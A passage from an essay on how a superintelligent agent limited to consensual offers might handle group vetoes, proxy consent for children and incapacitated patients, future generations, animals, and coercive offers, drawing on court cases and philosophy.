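The agent could agree to make such offers only to the whole group. If the three households had to decide together whether to close their shop, they would refuse, because they would lose 30 and be paid only 3.

Requiring everyone's agreement brings back the veto problem and makes it worse, because one person could then block goods that others could otherwise accept individually. In a town of 10,000, somebody would almost certainly object even to a useful medicine.

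A majority vote is easier to win, and in one respect it fits the consent-only rule well. If the majority votes no, the agent withholds its offer, which it is normally free to do, so nobody is forced into anything. But a majority could also stop the agent from offering a medicine that only an unpopular minority needs. A vote in favour doesn't protect the losers either. If 60 residents gain 1 each and 40 lose 5 each, the proposal passes despite a net loss of 140. Group approval therefore makes sense only for offers whose harm depends on how many people accept, and the agent has to check the total effect as well as the vote.

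For some of these offers, limiting how many people can accept works better than a vote. The village shop can stay open if only one household stops shopping there. The agent could choose that household by lottery and make no further offers, so that one household gains 1 and nobody loses. It would need to know roughly how many acceptances are safe, which a superintelligence should be good at estimating.

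The agent could also guarantee that nobody, whether they sign or refuse, will end up worse off than if it had made no offer to anyone. In the village, it would then have to compensate every household for the loss of the shop, which would cost 30 in total instead of 3. The guarantee needs no signatures, because it is a gift that people can decline. But the agent would have to estimate each person's loss, and people would have a reason to exaggerate, as the landowners did. With a large budget, the agent can accept some exaggeration. If it can't afford the guarantee, the offer may not be worth making.

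These rules bind only the agent that adopts them. A monopolist or a hostile government could still set people against each other, and the agent couldn't forbid it but could make a counteroffer. If someone else had made the original promises in the village, the agent could promise 1.1 to every household that refused to sign. Each household would then gain 0.1 more by refusing than by signing, whatever the others did, and the agent would save the shop for 3.3. But the other side might raise its offer, and people might start making threats like this in the hope that the agent would pay them to stop.

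A guarantee is least useful against a loss of influence. The agent can compensate a household for losing its shop, but people who have lost the power to hold the agent to its promises can't make it keep a promise to restore that power. The agent should therefore ask the whole society before taking over any work that the society depends on, keep enough people trained to do that work, and ask again at regular intervals while people can still take the work back. Some towns would vote no, and all their residents would go without better schools or courts, including those who wanted them.

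## Children and adults who cannot decide for themselves

A baby or a man in a coma can't answer an offer, so an agent that acts only with consent has to ask someone else on their behalf. Medicine and law have long had rules about whom to ask and how that person should decide, and the agent could mostly follow them.

### Capacity

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. A woman with moderate dementia may be able to decide who visits her but not whether to have heart surgery. The doctor who proposes a treatment usually assesses the patient's capacity for that decision, by checking whether the patient can understand the options, weigh them and express a choice. A court can settle disputes.

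| Arrangement | When it applies | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported decision-making | The person can decide with help | The person | Her own view, once someone has explained the options in a way she can follow |
| Advance directive | An adult has lost capacity but left instructions | The patient, in advance | The instructions |
| Substituted judgment | An adult has lost capacity and left no instructions that fit | A surrogate, usually a relative | What the patient said and valued, and so what she would have chosen |
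| Best interests | The patient never had capacity, or nobody knows her wishes | A parent, guardian or court | The likely benefits and burdens of each option |
| Assent | A child partly understands the treatment | A parent, who also seeks the child's agreement | The child's own words, with more weight as she matures |
| Presumed consent | An emergency leaves no time to find a proxy | The doctor | The danger, and any refusal the doctor knows of |

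The line between a child's view and an adult's decision can be hard to draw. The Irish Times' *Pregnant girl (16) can be given treatment despite religious objection* (2026) describes a daughter of Jehovah's Witnesses who told doctors late in her pregnancy that she didn't want a blood transfusion but that her baby could have one. Her doctor thought that she seemed to understand what a transfusion was and what might happen without it, but that her religious beliefs kept her from truly weighing the information. The girl told her court-appointed guardian that it would be easier if someone else decided, though she would still feel guilty. The judge gave her views some weight but allowed the treatment.

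The doctor's reasoning about religion is risky. A competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it, as a Massachusetts court confirmed in *In re Rena*, and many adults do so for religious reasons. If a strong belief proved that someone couldn't weigh information, none of these adults would count as competent. The girl's age and mixed feelings seem better grounds for the decision. A superintelligence would be especially prone to the doctor's mistake, because almost everyone would weigh evidence worse than it does. It should check whether a person can follow the reasons on each side, and should not treat disagreement with its own conclusion as a sign of incapacity.

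### Asking while people can still answer

The agent can help some people make their own decisions. A patient who seems confused may only need a hearing aid, an interpreter or a change of medication. Someone who is paralysed and can't speak may be able to answer through an eye-tracking device. If restoring a patient's capacity to decide requires a treatment that she can't yet agree to, the agent needs a proxy's permission for it.

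A superintelligence can also ask people about their wishes before they lose capacity. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write an advance directive, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. The superintelligence could talk through hundreds of situations with anyone willing, and ask again every year. It could also make sure doctors see the answers. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 percent of the time.

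Asking in advance would also solve much of the agent's problem with emergencies. Doctors who find a stranger unconscious and bleeding presume that he would agree to treatment, but a strict consent-only agent can't act on hypothetical consent. It could call an ambulance or tell a bystander how to stop the bleeding, but if nobody was nearby it would have to let him die. If the agent had asked him years earlier and he had agreed to emergency treatment, it could treat him with his actual consent.

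The agent won't have reached everyone to ask for consent in advance, and infants can't give it. It seems reasonable to relax the consent rule for these people when waiting would mean death or lasting injury, nobody with authority can answer in time, and the agent knows of no refusal. The exception would end as soon as someone could answer.

### Parents who refuse life-saving treatment

Parents normally decide for a young child. *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (Diekema, 2004) gives four reasons: most parents care about their children and know them better than outsiders do; they are well placed to balance the interests of the whole family; they should be free to raise children by their own values; and families need some privacy to flourish. These are good reasons to leave most decisions to parents, but they are much weaker when a child will die because of the parents' decision.

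American courts that overrule parents often cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), although it was not a medical case. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, let her nine-year-old niece, who was in her custody, offer religious magazines on the street. Massachusetts fined Prince under its child-labour law, and the Supreme Court upheld her convictions. It held that a state may limit a parent's authority to protect a child, even over a religious objection, and that religious freedom does not include a right to expose a child to "ill health or death". The Court wrote that parents may become martyrs themselves but may not make martyrs of children who are too young to choose for themselves.

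The Court said its ruling did not extend beyond the facts of the case. Justice Murphy dissented because he saw no evidence that Betty faced any "grave, immediate, substantial" harm. But in *Jehovah's Witnesses in the State of Washington v. King County Hospital* (1968), the Court applied *Prince* to blood transfusions in a single sentence. Judge Lindberg explained in the lower court's opinion that Washington judges had declared the children of Jehovah's Witnesses "dependent" to authorise transfusions over the parents' objections.

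The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *In the Matter of McCauley* (1991) shows how a court weighs such a refusal. Doctors suspected that eight-year-old Elisha McCauley had leukaemia, but she was so anaemic that they wouldn't do the confirmatory test until she had received blood. Her parents accepted every treatment except blood, which they believed would deprive a person of resurrection and eternal life. The hospital applied to a judge that evening, and he authorised transfusions after a hearing in the early hours of the next morning. The higher court agreed with him. Elisha would certainly die without treatment, and with it she had a substantial chance of a cure at little risk from the transfusions. The court held that these facts outweighed her parents' sincere beliefs, and her own as far as an eight-year-old could hold them.

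The court asked what was in Elisha's best interests. Diekema thinks this is the wrong test for overruling parents, because they don't have to do what is best for a child in other matters. Nobody forces them to choose the best school, or to leave a child at home because driving to a coffee shop carries some risk. He proposes a harm threshold instead: the state should intervene only if the parents' refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the other options. The harm must also be imminent, and the treatment must be necessary, proven to work and clearly worth its burdens. There must be no other option that would prevent the harm equally well and be more acceptable to the parents. The state must also treat similar cases alike, and most parents would have to find its intervention reasonable.

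Diekema applies the threshold to several kinds of refusal:

- The state should overrule parents who refuse a life-saving transfusion, or insulin for a diabetic child, whatever their reason.
- It should also overrule parents who refuse pain relief for a child with cancer, if nothing milder works, because severe pain is a serious harm even when it doesn't threaten life.
- Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware with lymphoma, had less than a 40 percent chance of survival with chemotherapy and none without it. The treatment was itself dangerous, and the state's Supreme Court let his parents refuse.
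- Parents may usually refuse routine vaccines where most other children are immune, but not a tetanus vaccine for an unprotected child with a deep, dirty wound.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court also protected a refusal of routine vaccines in *Care and Protection of Eve* (2025), but for a different reason. The state had temporary custody of a baby and wanted to vaccinate her over her parents' religious objections. The court barred this mainly because Massachusetts exempts other religious families from its school vaccine rules and had not vaccinated the baby's three siblings in its care.

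Diekema accepts that "significant" and "serious" are open to interpretation, but replies that they at least direct attention to the right question. A bigger problem is that his harm threshold is open to the same objection he makes to a best-interests test, that it can't settle whose values count. His example is Jehovah's Witnesses, who may believe that a transfusion would deprive their child of salvation. Such parents would also say that the transfusion is the serious harm.

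The passage about martyrs in *Prince* offers a better answer, which is to keep the child alive until she can choose her own beliefs. This isn't completely neutral, because the parents believe the transfusion will already have harmed her by then. But a court can check a blood count, unlike a claim about the afterlife. Parental authority also exists largely for the child's sake, so it is a poor reason to let her die. Diekema's threshold seems right to allow force in cases like Elisha's while leaving ordinary decisions to parents.

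### Offers to guardians

A consent-only agent can't overrule anyone, but it could prevent many of these disputes. Elisha's parents objected only to blood, so a good blood substitute would have satisfied both them and her doctors. The agent could also help doctors consider every option and appreciate what lies behind a family's choices. The Canadian Paediatric Society's guidance on medical neglect mentions failings by doctors in both areas.

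Better medicine would also change how courts decide. If Colin's treatment had been safe and offered a 95 percent chance of survival, his parents might have accepted it. If they hadn't, the court would have had a much stronger reason to overrule them.

A guardian's acceptance of an offer for a child is weaker evidence that the offer is good than a patient's acceptance of their own, because the child has to live with the result. In Udaipur, parents received lentils for having their children vaccinated, which was good for the children. An agent that rewards parents must check that the child benefits too.

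Sometimes the guardian is mistaken and better information doesn't help. The Irish Times' *Judge orders potentially life-saving medication for girl against mother’s wishes* (2026) describes a mother who did not accept that her teenage daughter had epilepsy and blamed "electromagnetic" forces for the girl's seizures. The agent could offer to explain the test results, but someone who rejects the diagnosis may reject the results too. Ireland's child and family agency, with the father's support, obtained a court order for the medication.

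The agent could supply medicine under a court order if its rule recognises a court as a proxy. English law already treats courts this way. In *An NHS Trust v Child B & Ors*, where both parents opposed a transfusion, the judge noted that only the court could consent to it. The agent would then have a proxy's permission, although the state would be using its power to overrule the parents. In a country without working courts, a child whose parents refused the medicine would go untreated.

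Some children have no guardian. The agent could search for relatives and pay a lawyer to ask a court to appoint a guardian, but until the court did so, it could give the child little beyond emergency care.

Abusive guardians are a worse problem. An adult who is beaten at home can accept a place in a shelter, but a two-year-old can't, and if the abusive father is the only guardian, he will probably refuse on the child's behalf. The agent can give the authorities evidence and offer to pay for a foster home, but if they do nothing, the child stays with the father.

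### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

When an adult has lost capacity, a surrogate using substituted judgment has to predict what the patient would have chosen. In 2006, Shalowitz and co-authors reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, and separately asked their surrogates to guess the patients' answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports a total of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers.

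The surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 68 percent of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. Some smaller studies had more encouraging results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one from 1997 in which surrogates predicted more accurately after listening to the patient discuss her values with a member of the research team. The agent could offer to lead such conversations, though the review suggests that talking alone wouldn't help much.

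Even surrogates with a high accuracy rate can be poor at predicting what patients want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, surrogates were 96 percent accurate about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so someone who guessed "yes" every time would have been 97.5 percent accurate. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who didn't want the drug. Kappa is a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. It was 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for a question about joining a drug trial.

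### Preference predictors

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool to help surrogates make medical decisions for incapacitated patients. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about imagined medical situations and use traits such as age, education and religion to estimate what a patient would want. Critics object that a decision about a patient should reflect her own values, not those of people with similar traits.

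Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues try to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Their predictor, the P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own material, such as social media posts. They argue from recent AI research that such a tool is technically feasible. That makes the idea plausible, but we still don't know how accurate the predictor would be for real patients.

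*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the proposal, while Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) continue to defend it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. One reason for doubt is that few people write much about ventilators or feeding tubes. Anyone who does has nearly written an advance directive already, and for everyone else the model must work from unrelated material, such as holiday photos and arguments about football. A superintelligence might be able to infer more from such material than a doctor could, but it would have to prove this ability.

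A fair test would focus on patients with unusual wishes. In the stroke study, a model that predicted every patient would want the drug, because most people do, would have been right more often than the relatives but wrong about all five patients who didn't want it.

Relatives seem open to such a tool as long as they still make the decisions. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. Many wanted to decide for themselves how to use the prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's co-authors, suggests in an article by Stacey Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors could consult the predictions and give them some weight.

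### Whether a prediction could replace consent

Suppose a superintelligence could predict patients' choices, including unusual ones, with 99 percent accuracy. If relatives are right 68 percent of the time, they would go against the patient's wishes in 32 of every 100 decisions, while the superintelligence would do so in only one. Ignoring its predictions would be hard to justify to the 31 additional patients whose wishes would not be followed.

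*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others ought to act on that decision. Even a perfect prediction doesn't establish the moral claim. It also isn't permission, just as a woman who would have accepted a marriage proposal isn't married if nobody asked her.

When a patient can't say what she wants, the alternative to a prediction of her choice is usually someone else's guess. The prediction should count heavily as evidence, but the agent that makes it shouldn't also decide, because it would have its own view of what was good for her and she couldn't correct it. A surrogate or court should decide, with access to the prediction and the record of errors in the agent's past predictions.

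A person could also agree in advance that doctors should follow the model's prediction if she loses capacity. The model would then work like a proxy she had chosen, and doctors who followed its prediction would have her actual consent. She could set limits, for example that nobody may turn off her life support because of a prediction alone.

Prediction is less useful when a patient's values have changed. A woman of 60 may write that she would refuse antibiotics if she developed severe dementia. At 80 she has the dementia and catches pneumonia, but until last week she seemed to enjoy her days in the garden. A model trained on her old letters could predict her earlier answer perfectly, and her family would still have to decide whether that answer should bind her now.

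A small child has no earlier values from which the agent could predict her choice. The agent could try to forecast what Elisha McCauley would think at 30, but her opinion might depend on who raised her and whether she received the transfusion. She might regret the transfusion if she grew up in her parents' faith, or be grateful for it if she left. The forecast could therefore change with the decision it was supposed to guide, so a guardian or court would still have to judge what was good for her.

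## Future people and animals

Future people and animals are harder to consult than Elisha McCauley was. A forecast of what she would think at 30 at least concerns one particular girl. People who will live three centuries from now can't answer an offer or choose someone to answer it for them, and neither can animals such as hens. If their good counts at all, future people and animals may well be the majority of those a benevolent agent could help.

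### A policy that changes who is born

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1983) asks what is wrong with a risky energy policy whose victims live far in the future. Suppose a country can choose between a safe policy and a cheaper one that leaves buried waste. The cheaper policy makes everyone slightly richer for 300 years, but then the waste leaks and many people die at 40. Over those centuries, the policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. A child conceived a month later is a different child, so after 300 years probably nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy.

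One of the victims, Ana, had forty good years, and she would never have existed under the safe policy. If her life was worth living, the cheap policy was not worse for her, and the same is true of everyone else the leak killed. The non-identity problem is that the policy seems plainly wrong even though it left nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Someone who complains usually compares what happened to her with what should have happened to her. Ana can't make that comparison, because she wouldn't have existed in the better history.

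Consent is no easier to define. Nobody affected exists when the country decides, and even a perfect forecast of their answers wouldn't help, because the decision determines who will exist to answer. Whether the country picks the cheap policy or the safe one, the people who result can say they are glad it did, but they will be different people in each case. The participation constraint can't rank the policies either, because for these people "refusing" would mean never having lived.

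Parfit's solution is to compare the two populations. On his view, a policy can be bad without being worse for anybody, because the lives it leads to go less well than the lives others would have had instead. The yardstick (C − N) / (U − N) already allows this comparison, since it adds up good regardless of whose it is. But adding becomes awkward when the populations differ in size. A million lives worth 100 each total 100 million, while 200 million lives worth 1 each total 200 million. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that some theories that solve Parfit's puzzle lead directly to this "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes.

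### Gold from the air

Another response is to deny that harm requires a comparison. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defended this view in a 1999 article about lawsuits in which a child seeks damages for being born with a serious condition. She counts pain, broken limbs and death as harms whatever the alternative. On her account, the leak harms Ana even though Ana would otherwise never have lived.

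Singh, in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, summarises Shiffrin's main example. A rich man, Wealthy, wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, who don't need money. He can only do so by dropping cubes of gold from a plane. He takes care to miss everyone, and most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky may be better off overall, since he gets some gold, but Shiffrin thinks Wealthy still owes him damages.

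A rescuer who has to break a drowning man's arm to pull him out of the water owes him nothing, because she caused a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. Wealthy, by contrast, caused harm to confer what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't consist in preventing or removing a harm. Shiffrin concludes that we may not seriously harm someone without consent for the sake of a pure benefit, even a large one. On this view, a surgeon may not break an unconsenting patient's arm to give him a superb memory or twenty extra IQ points.

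Having a child looks more like dropping gold on people than like rescuing them. Nobody suffers from not existing, so birth saves no one, and every life includes pain that the person never agreed to. Shiffrin doesn't condemn parenthood itself, but she thinks it is wrong to have a child without a commitment to share or ease the burdens the child will bear. Singh doubts that this commitment is enough, because promising to compensate someone doesn't normally make it permissible to injure them.

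There are several objections.

- Wealthy could have killed someone. A set of lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*, suggests that this risk may be what we condemn, and that the case is less clear without it.
- David DeGrazia distinguishes imposing a harm from exposing someone to it. Parents mostly do the second.
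- The same lecture notes observe that we may be more confident that ordinary parents owe no damages than we are of Shiffrin's premises. In that case we should reject a premise.

Perhaps the most important difference is that Unlucky had a healthy arm and a life of his own before the gold fell, whereas a future child has no earlier life for its parents to interrupt. The example is good evidence that we shouldn't gamble with an existing person's body to enrich him, but weaker evidence about whom we may create.

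A consent-only agent can still use the distinction between preventing harm and adding benefits. Much of what it could do for future people prevents harm, such as sealing buried waste or stopping a pandemic, and Shiffrin's rule allows that. The rule would forbid editing embryos for better memory if the edit carried a serious risk, and it does not permit the agent to create people for the sake of their happiness. That second limit could mean losing a lot of good if happy lives that never begin count as a loss. The agent could recover some of that good by helping people who want children to have them.

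### Guessing what the unborn would say

Guessing what a person would agree to isn't permission when she can answer for herself. Unborn people can't answer, so the case for using hypothetical consent is stronger for them. Singh distinguishes two versions of it. The subjective version is based on what a particular person would accept, given her own aims. It fails for people who don't exist yet because they have no aims. Genes and circumstances are a poor guide to the aims they will have, as parents discover when siblings want different things.

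Under the objective version, consent depends on what anyone would have reason to accept. This works when the aim is to prevent serious harm, since no one has reason to want poisoned water. It is much weaker for pure benefits. In Singh's example, a tour leader on a train sees a magnificent sunset and can wake the sleeping passengers in time only by sending a mild electric current through their seats. We might presume that they would agree, but only because the shock is trivial, unlike the burdens of a whole life.

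An agent that relies on guesses about what future people would want may come to guess whatever suits its plans, and people who don't yet exist can't correct it. It should therefore presume only the most obvious wishes, such as a wish for clean water.

### A commissioner for future generations

The living can also appoint someone to speak for the unborn. Wales was the first country to create a commissioner for future generations, according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. Welsh law makes the commissioner a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, advises public bodies and publishes a progress report every five years. His office, Future Generations Cymru, says his job is to "support and challenge" Wales to make decisions in the interests of people not yet born.

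The Big Issue reports that the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has no power to take forceful action against public bodies that plan badly, and that an attempt to create an English commissioner with stronger legal powers failed. In March 2026 a committee of the Welsh Parliament found that public bodies still put short-term budgets ahead of long-term thinking, and that the Act that created the commissioner's post lacks the power to hold them to account (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026).

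The commissioner's tools resemble those of a consent-only agent without money. His experience suggests that advice alone achieves only modest results when the costs fall in this year's budget. A rich agent could do better by paying a council the extra cost of building a drain that lasts a century.

Such a commissioner probably couldn't give proxy consent. When a parent consents for a child, the parent knows the child, a court can review the decision, and the child may later complain about it. The future people the commissioner represents can't instruct or dismiss him, and his advice helps determine who they will be. He can speak for interests that anyone born later will have, but hardly for particular people. The agent could more safely treat his objection as a warning than his approval as permission, and it shouldn't choose him or pay his salary.

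### What an animal can agree to

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that a dog consents to a walk when it responds eagerly to being asked. Pepper and Healey disagree in *Interspecies Justice*, because consenting means deliberately waiving a right, which requires knowing that one has the right and intending to release someone from a duty. A dog knows what a walk is, but it almost certainly has no concept of a right. Wanting something isn't enough for consent either, since a patient may badly want an operation and still refuse it on religious grounds, in which case the surgeon must not operate.

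Pepper and Healey propose assent and dissent instead. An animal assents when its behaviour shows that it willingly goes along with something, as when a dog familiar with cars climbs into one. It dissents by struggling, hiding or refusing to move. The higher the stakes, the clearer the assent must be. Standing still may be enough to show assent to being stroked but not to carrying a rider, and a frightened animal may stand still without assenting.

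An animal's refusal is binding only on matters it is competent to judge. A cat can judge whether it wants to be stroked, but presumably not whether it needs a vaccine, so its struggles at the vet's aren't binding. They are still a reason to find a gentler method.

Animals that live with people often need help to act on their preferences. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, compare them to young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. They cite work by Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers on "dependent agency", in which a person has wishes of her own but needs others to read them from her gestures and sounds and help her carry them out. Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens on this model, and that people should learn what they want by offering them real alternatives and watching what they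 choose. Given the chance to live more independently, most horses might spend less time with humans, while many dogs might seek more.

A superintelligence might understand what animals want far better than people do. But its interpretations would be hard to check, and those who interpret the wishes of others tend to favor interpretations that suit themselves.

### Farmed animals

Bill and Lou were oxen who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. After Lou injured his leg, Bill refused to work with a new partner, expressing dissent about as clearly as an ox can. The college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers. A nearby sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college declined. It argued that the oxen would go on consuming resources and emitting greenhouse gases without doing any work. It also said the move would distress them, a claim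 that Kymlicka and Donaldson dismiss as a self-interested projection.

An agent limited to consensual offers would have been in the same position as the sanctuary. Farmed animals have owners, so the agent can help them only by persuading or paying people. More money might not have persuaded the college, but an offer to offset the oxen's emissions would at least have addressed its stated reason for refusing.

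Farmers slaughter billions of animals a year, and most of them farm to make money. To illustrate the cost of buying them out, suppose a country has 1,000 pig farms, each of which sends 10,000 pigs to slaughter and makes a profit of $100,000 every year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, each farm's future profits are worth $2 million today, so the agent could buy out all the farms for about $2 billion if every owner accepted that price. This is equivalent to $100 million a year for 10 million pigs, or $10 a pig.

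But people would still want pork. If farms abroad replaced 60 percent of the lost supply, only 4 million fewer pigs would be slaughtered each year, and the cost would rise to $25 per pig spared. New farms might also open in the hope of a buyout. A substitute that people liked better than pork would avoid both problems and would require only shoppers' consent.

The buyout would do little for pigs already alive unless the agent also bought them and gave them somewhere to live. It would mainly prevent future pigs from being born. That is a gain if their lives would have been miserable, but it might reduce the total good if their lives would have been good, as on some small farms.

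### Wild animals

Most wild animals have no owner, so the agent can often help them without an owner's consent. People disagree about whether it should.

The case for helping wild animals starts from how many of them die young. If a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs in a lifetime and the population stays level, on average two survive to replace their parents and 1,998 die first. Many adult animals starve, sicken or are eaten. If tadpoles can suffer, a single pond could contain a great deal of suffering, and its natural causes don't make it any better for them.

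Kymlicka and Donaldson think wild animals have a right to their own territory and to autonomy on it, much as a sovereign people does. In a later book, *Animals and the Right to Politics*, they argue that animals are entitled to collective self-determination (Meijer discusses the book with Donaldson in *Doing Politics with Animals*). An agent that redesigned a forest for the animals' benefit would be governing them without their agreement.

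*Zoopolitan Citizenship* (2014) objects that this approach in effect narrows the rights wild animals might have. The comparison with sovereignty also seems strained for the frogs. Pepper and Healey cite the survival of wild animals as evidence that they can run their own lives. That is fair for an adult wolf, but nearly all the tadpoles do not survive.

Another argument against intervening is that we know too little. If someone saves deer from wolves, the deer may soon become too numerous and starve. This is a strong reason for people to hold back, but a superintelligence might be able to predict such effects. It could begin with small, reversible trials. Contraception, for example, might leave fewer fawns to starve, but like Parfit's policies, it would also change which fawns are born.

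### Two readings of the rule

The definition of a consent-only agent leaves open what the agent may do to beings who can neither accept nor decline an offer. A strict reading forbids it to act on them at all, while a permissive reading allows it to help them whenever no competent person objects.

Suppose the agent could protect foxes from rabies by leaving out bait that contains a vaccine. The strict reading forbids this, just as the rule forbids slipping a vaccine into a town's water supply. The agent could have asked the townspeople, but foxes can't answer, so for them the rule would only guarantee that no one ever gets permission to save them. The strict agent could still give the bait to a willing ranger, who isn't bound by the rule. The foxes would then get the same vaccine, still without having agreed to it.

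The choice of reading matters less for future people. Sealing a waste store, for example, requires permission only from the living people who control it, because the agent is acting on the store rather than on the people it will protect. If "acting on" someone included changing whether she is ever born, the strict reading would forbid almost everything. The choice also doesn't matter much for farmed animals, because even the permissive reading lets the owner, a competent person who profits from the animal, veto an action by objecting.

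The table uses invented figures for the good that an unrestricted agent could do and the part that each reading allows.

| Who benefits | Unrestricted agent | Strict reading | Permissive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Future people | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Farmed animals | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Wild animals | 400 | 20 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 270 | 550 |

The strict agent achieves 34 percent of the possible good and the permissive agent 69 percent. If the good of wild animals counts a tenth as much, the shares are 57 and 64 percent. So the choice between the agents matters a lot to someone who thinks that wild animals suffer greatly and that an agent could safely help them, but only slightly to someone who doubts either.

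The permissive figure also depends on whose objections count. Among billions of people, somebody will object to vaccinating foxes. If a single objection can block a plan, the permissive agent can do little more for wild animals than the strict one, while if no objection can, it may do what it likes with most of the living world, including the forests and fisheries people depend on. A reasonable compromise would count objections from the people who live with the results, through their governments where they have them, and require the agent to announce its plans in time for them to object. The animals' behaviour should count too. If deer keep leaving a valley the agent has improved for them, it should stop and find out why.

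## When an offer is coercive

A coercive offer is a proposal that looks like an offer but makes accepting it less voluntary. For example, if a patient will die without the agent's cure and the agent attaches a demand to it, her agreement may be no freer than that of someone who hands a robber her purse. Philosophers disagree about which proposals are coercive offers, if any are. A consent-only agent has to take a position on this because it may make offers but not threats.

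### Threats, offers and baselines

The same wording can express a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company. The standard test compares the proposal with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. The proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave her worse off than the baseline, and an offer if refusing would leave her no worse off and accepting would leave her better off. The robber makes a threat because people who keep their money normally stay alive. A travel agent selling a holiday package makes an offer, since someone who turns it down wouldn't normally have got the holiday for free.

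Most writers hold that only threats coerce, and that some threats are too trivial to be coercive. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) requires that complying leave the recipient better off, by some minimum amount, than refusing and suffering the consequence. If losing her purse would make a victim 10 units worse off and dying would make her 10,000 units worse off, complying leaves her 9,990 units better off than refusing, which is surely enough. Someone who pays $199 to keep ink off a $200 jacket is only $1 better off, and Zimmerman isn't sure whether that is enough.

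A threat-offer combines a reward with a penalty, such as "Work on the dike and I'll pay you; refuse and I'll cut off your water." By the standard test it is a threat, because refusing leaves the recipient worse off. The encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers* reports that theorists think how coercive a threat-offer is depends mainly on how strong the threat is, not on how attractive the reward is.

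### The slave owner and the drug supplier

Robert Nozick set out this approach in a 1969 article, describing the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". That could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and two of his examples show why the choice matters. In one, a man who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. In the other, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict his dose for $20 now demands both the $20 and an unpleasant task.

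| | If he refuses | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what ought to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | His owner beats him | Offer, since the owner beats him anyway | Threat, since nobody should beat or own him |
| Addict | He gets no drug | Threat, since he usually gets it for $20 | Not a threat, if the supplier shouldn't sell drugs at all |

Nozick thinks the slave and the addict both face threats. He therefore proposes that when the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, we use whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers the morally required course, in which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the usual sale.

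Michael Gorr would always set the baseline by the recipient's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people would like many things, including wages for no work, so under Gorr's view an employer who fires idle workers would be coercing them. Nozick's rule avoids this problem because it uses preferences only to choose between two baselines.

The expected baseline can't be enough by itself to judge whether a superintelligence's offer is coercive, because that baseline depends on how the superintelligence has behaved. If it had always let sick people die, offering a cure would count as an improvement almost regardless of what it demanded in return.

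### Imagining the proposer away

Harry Frankfurt noticed a different fault in baselines that depend on what the proposer usually does. They imply that a butcher threatens his customers whenever he raises his prices, even if they can buy meat elsewhere. Zimmerman suggests that it can be better to ask what the recipient could do for herself if the proposer had made no proposal. A subtraction baseline goes further and removes the proposer altogether. Without the robber, his victim would keep both her purse and her life, and without the slave owner, the slave would be free.

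A subtraction baseline is far too lenient towards someone who is the only source of help. Without the lifeguard the swimmer drowns, and without the superintelligence the patient has no cure, so neither proposal would count as a threat, however high the price. Frankfurt himself wouldn't accept that result, because he thinks a seller's demand becomes coercive when the seller takes improper advantage of a customer who depends on him.

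Zimmerman thinks that taking advantage of someone's need is exploitation, which may be just as bad as coercion but is a different wrong. He thinks an offer is coercive only if the recipient would strongly prefer to have started from another feasible situation and the proposer actively keeps her from it. He imagines a factory owner who kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and offers him a terrible job there. The owner of the island's only other factory finds the man starving and makes the same offer. Both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

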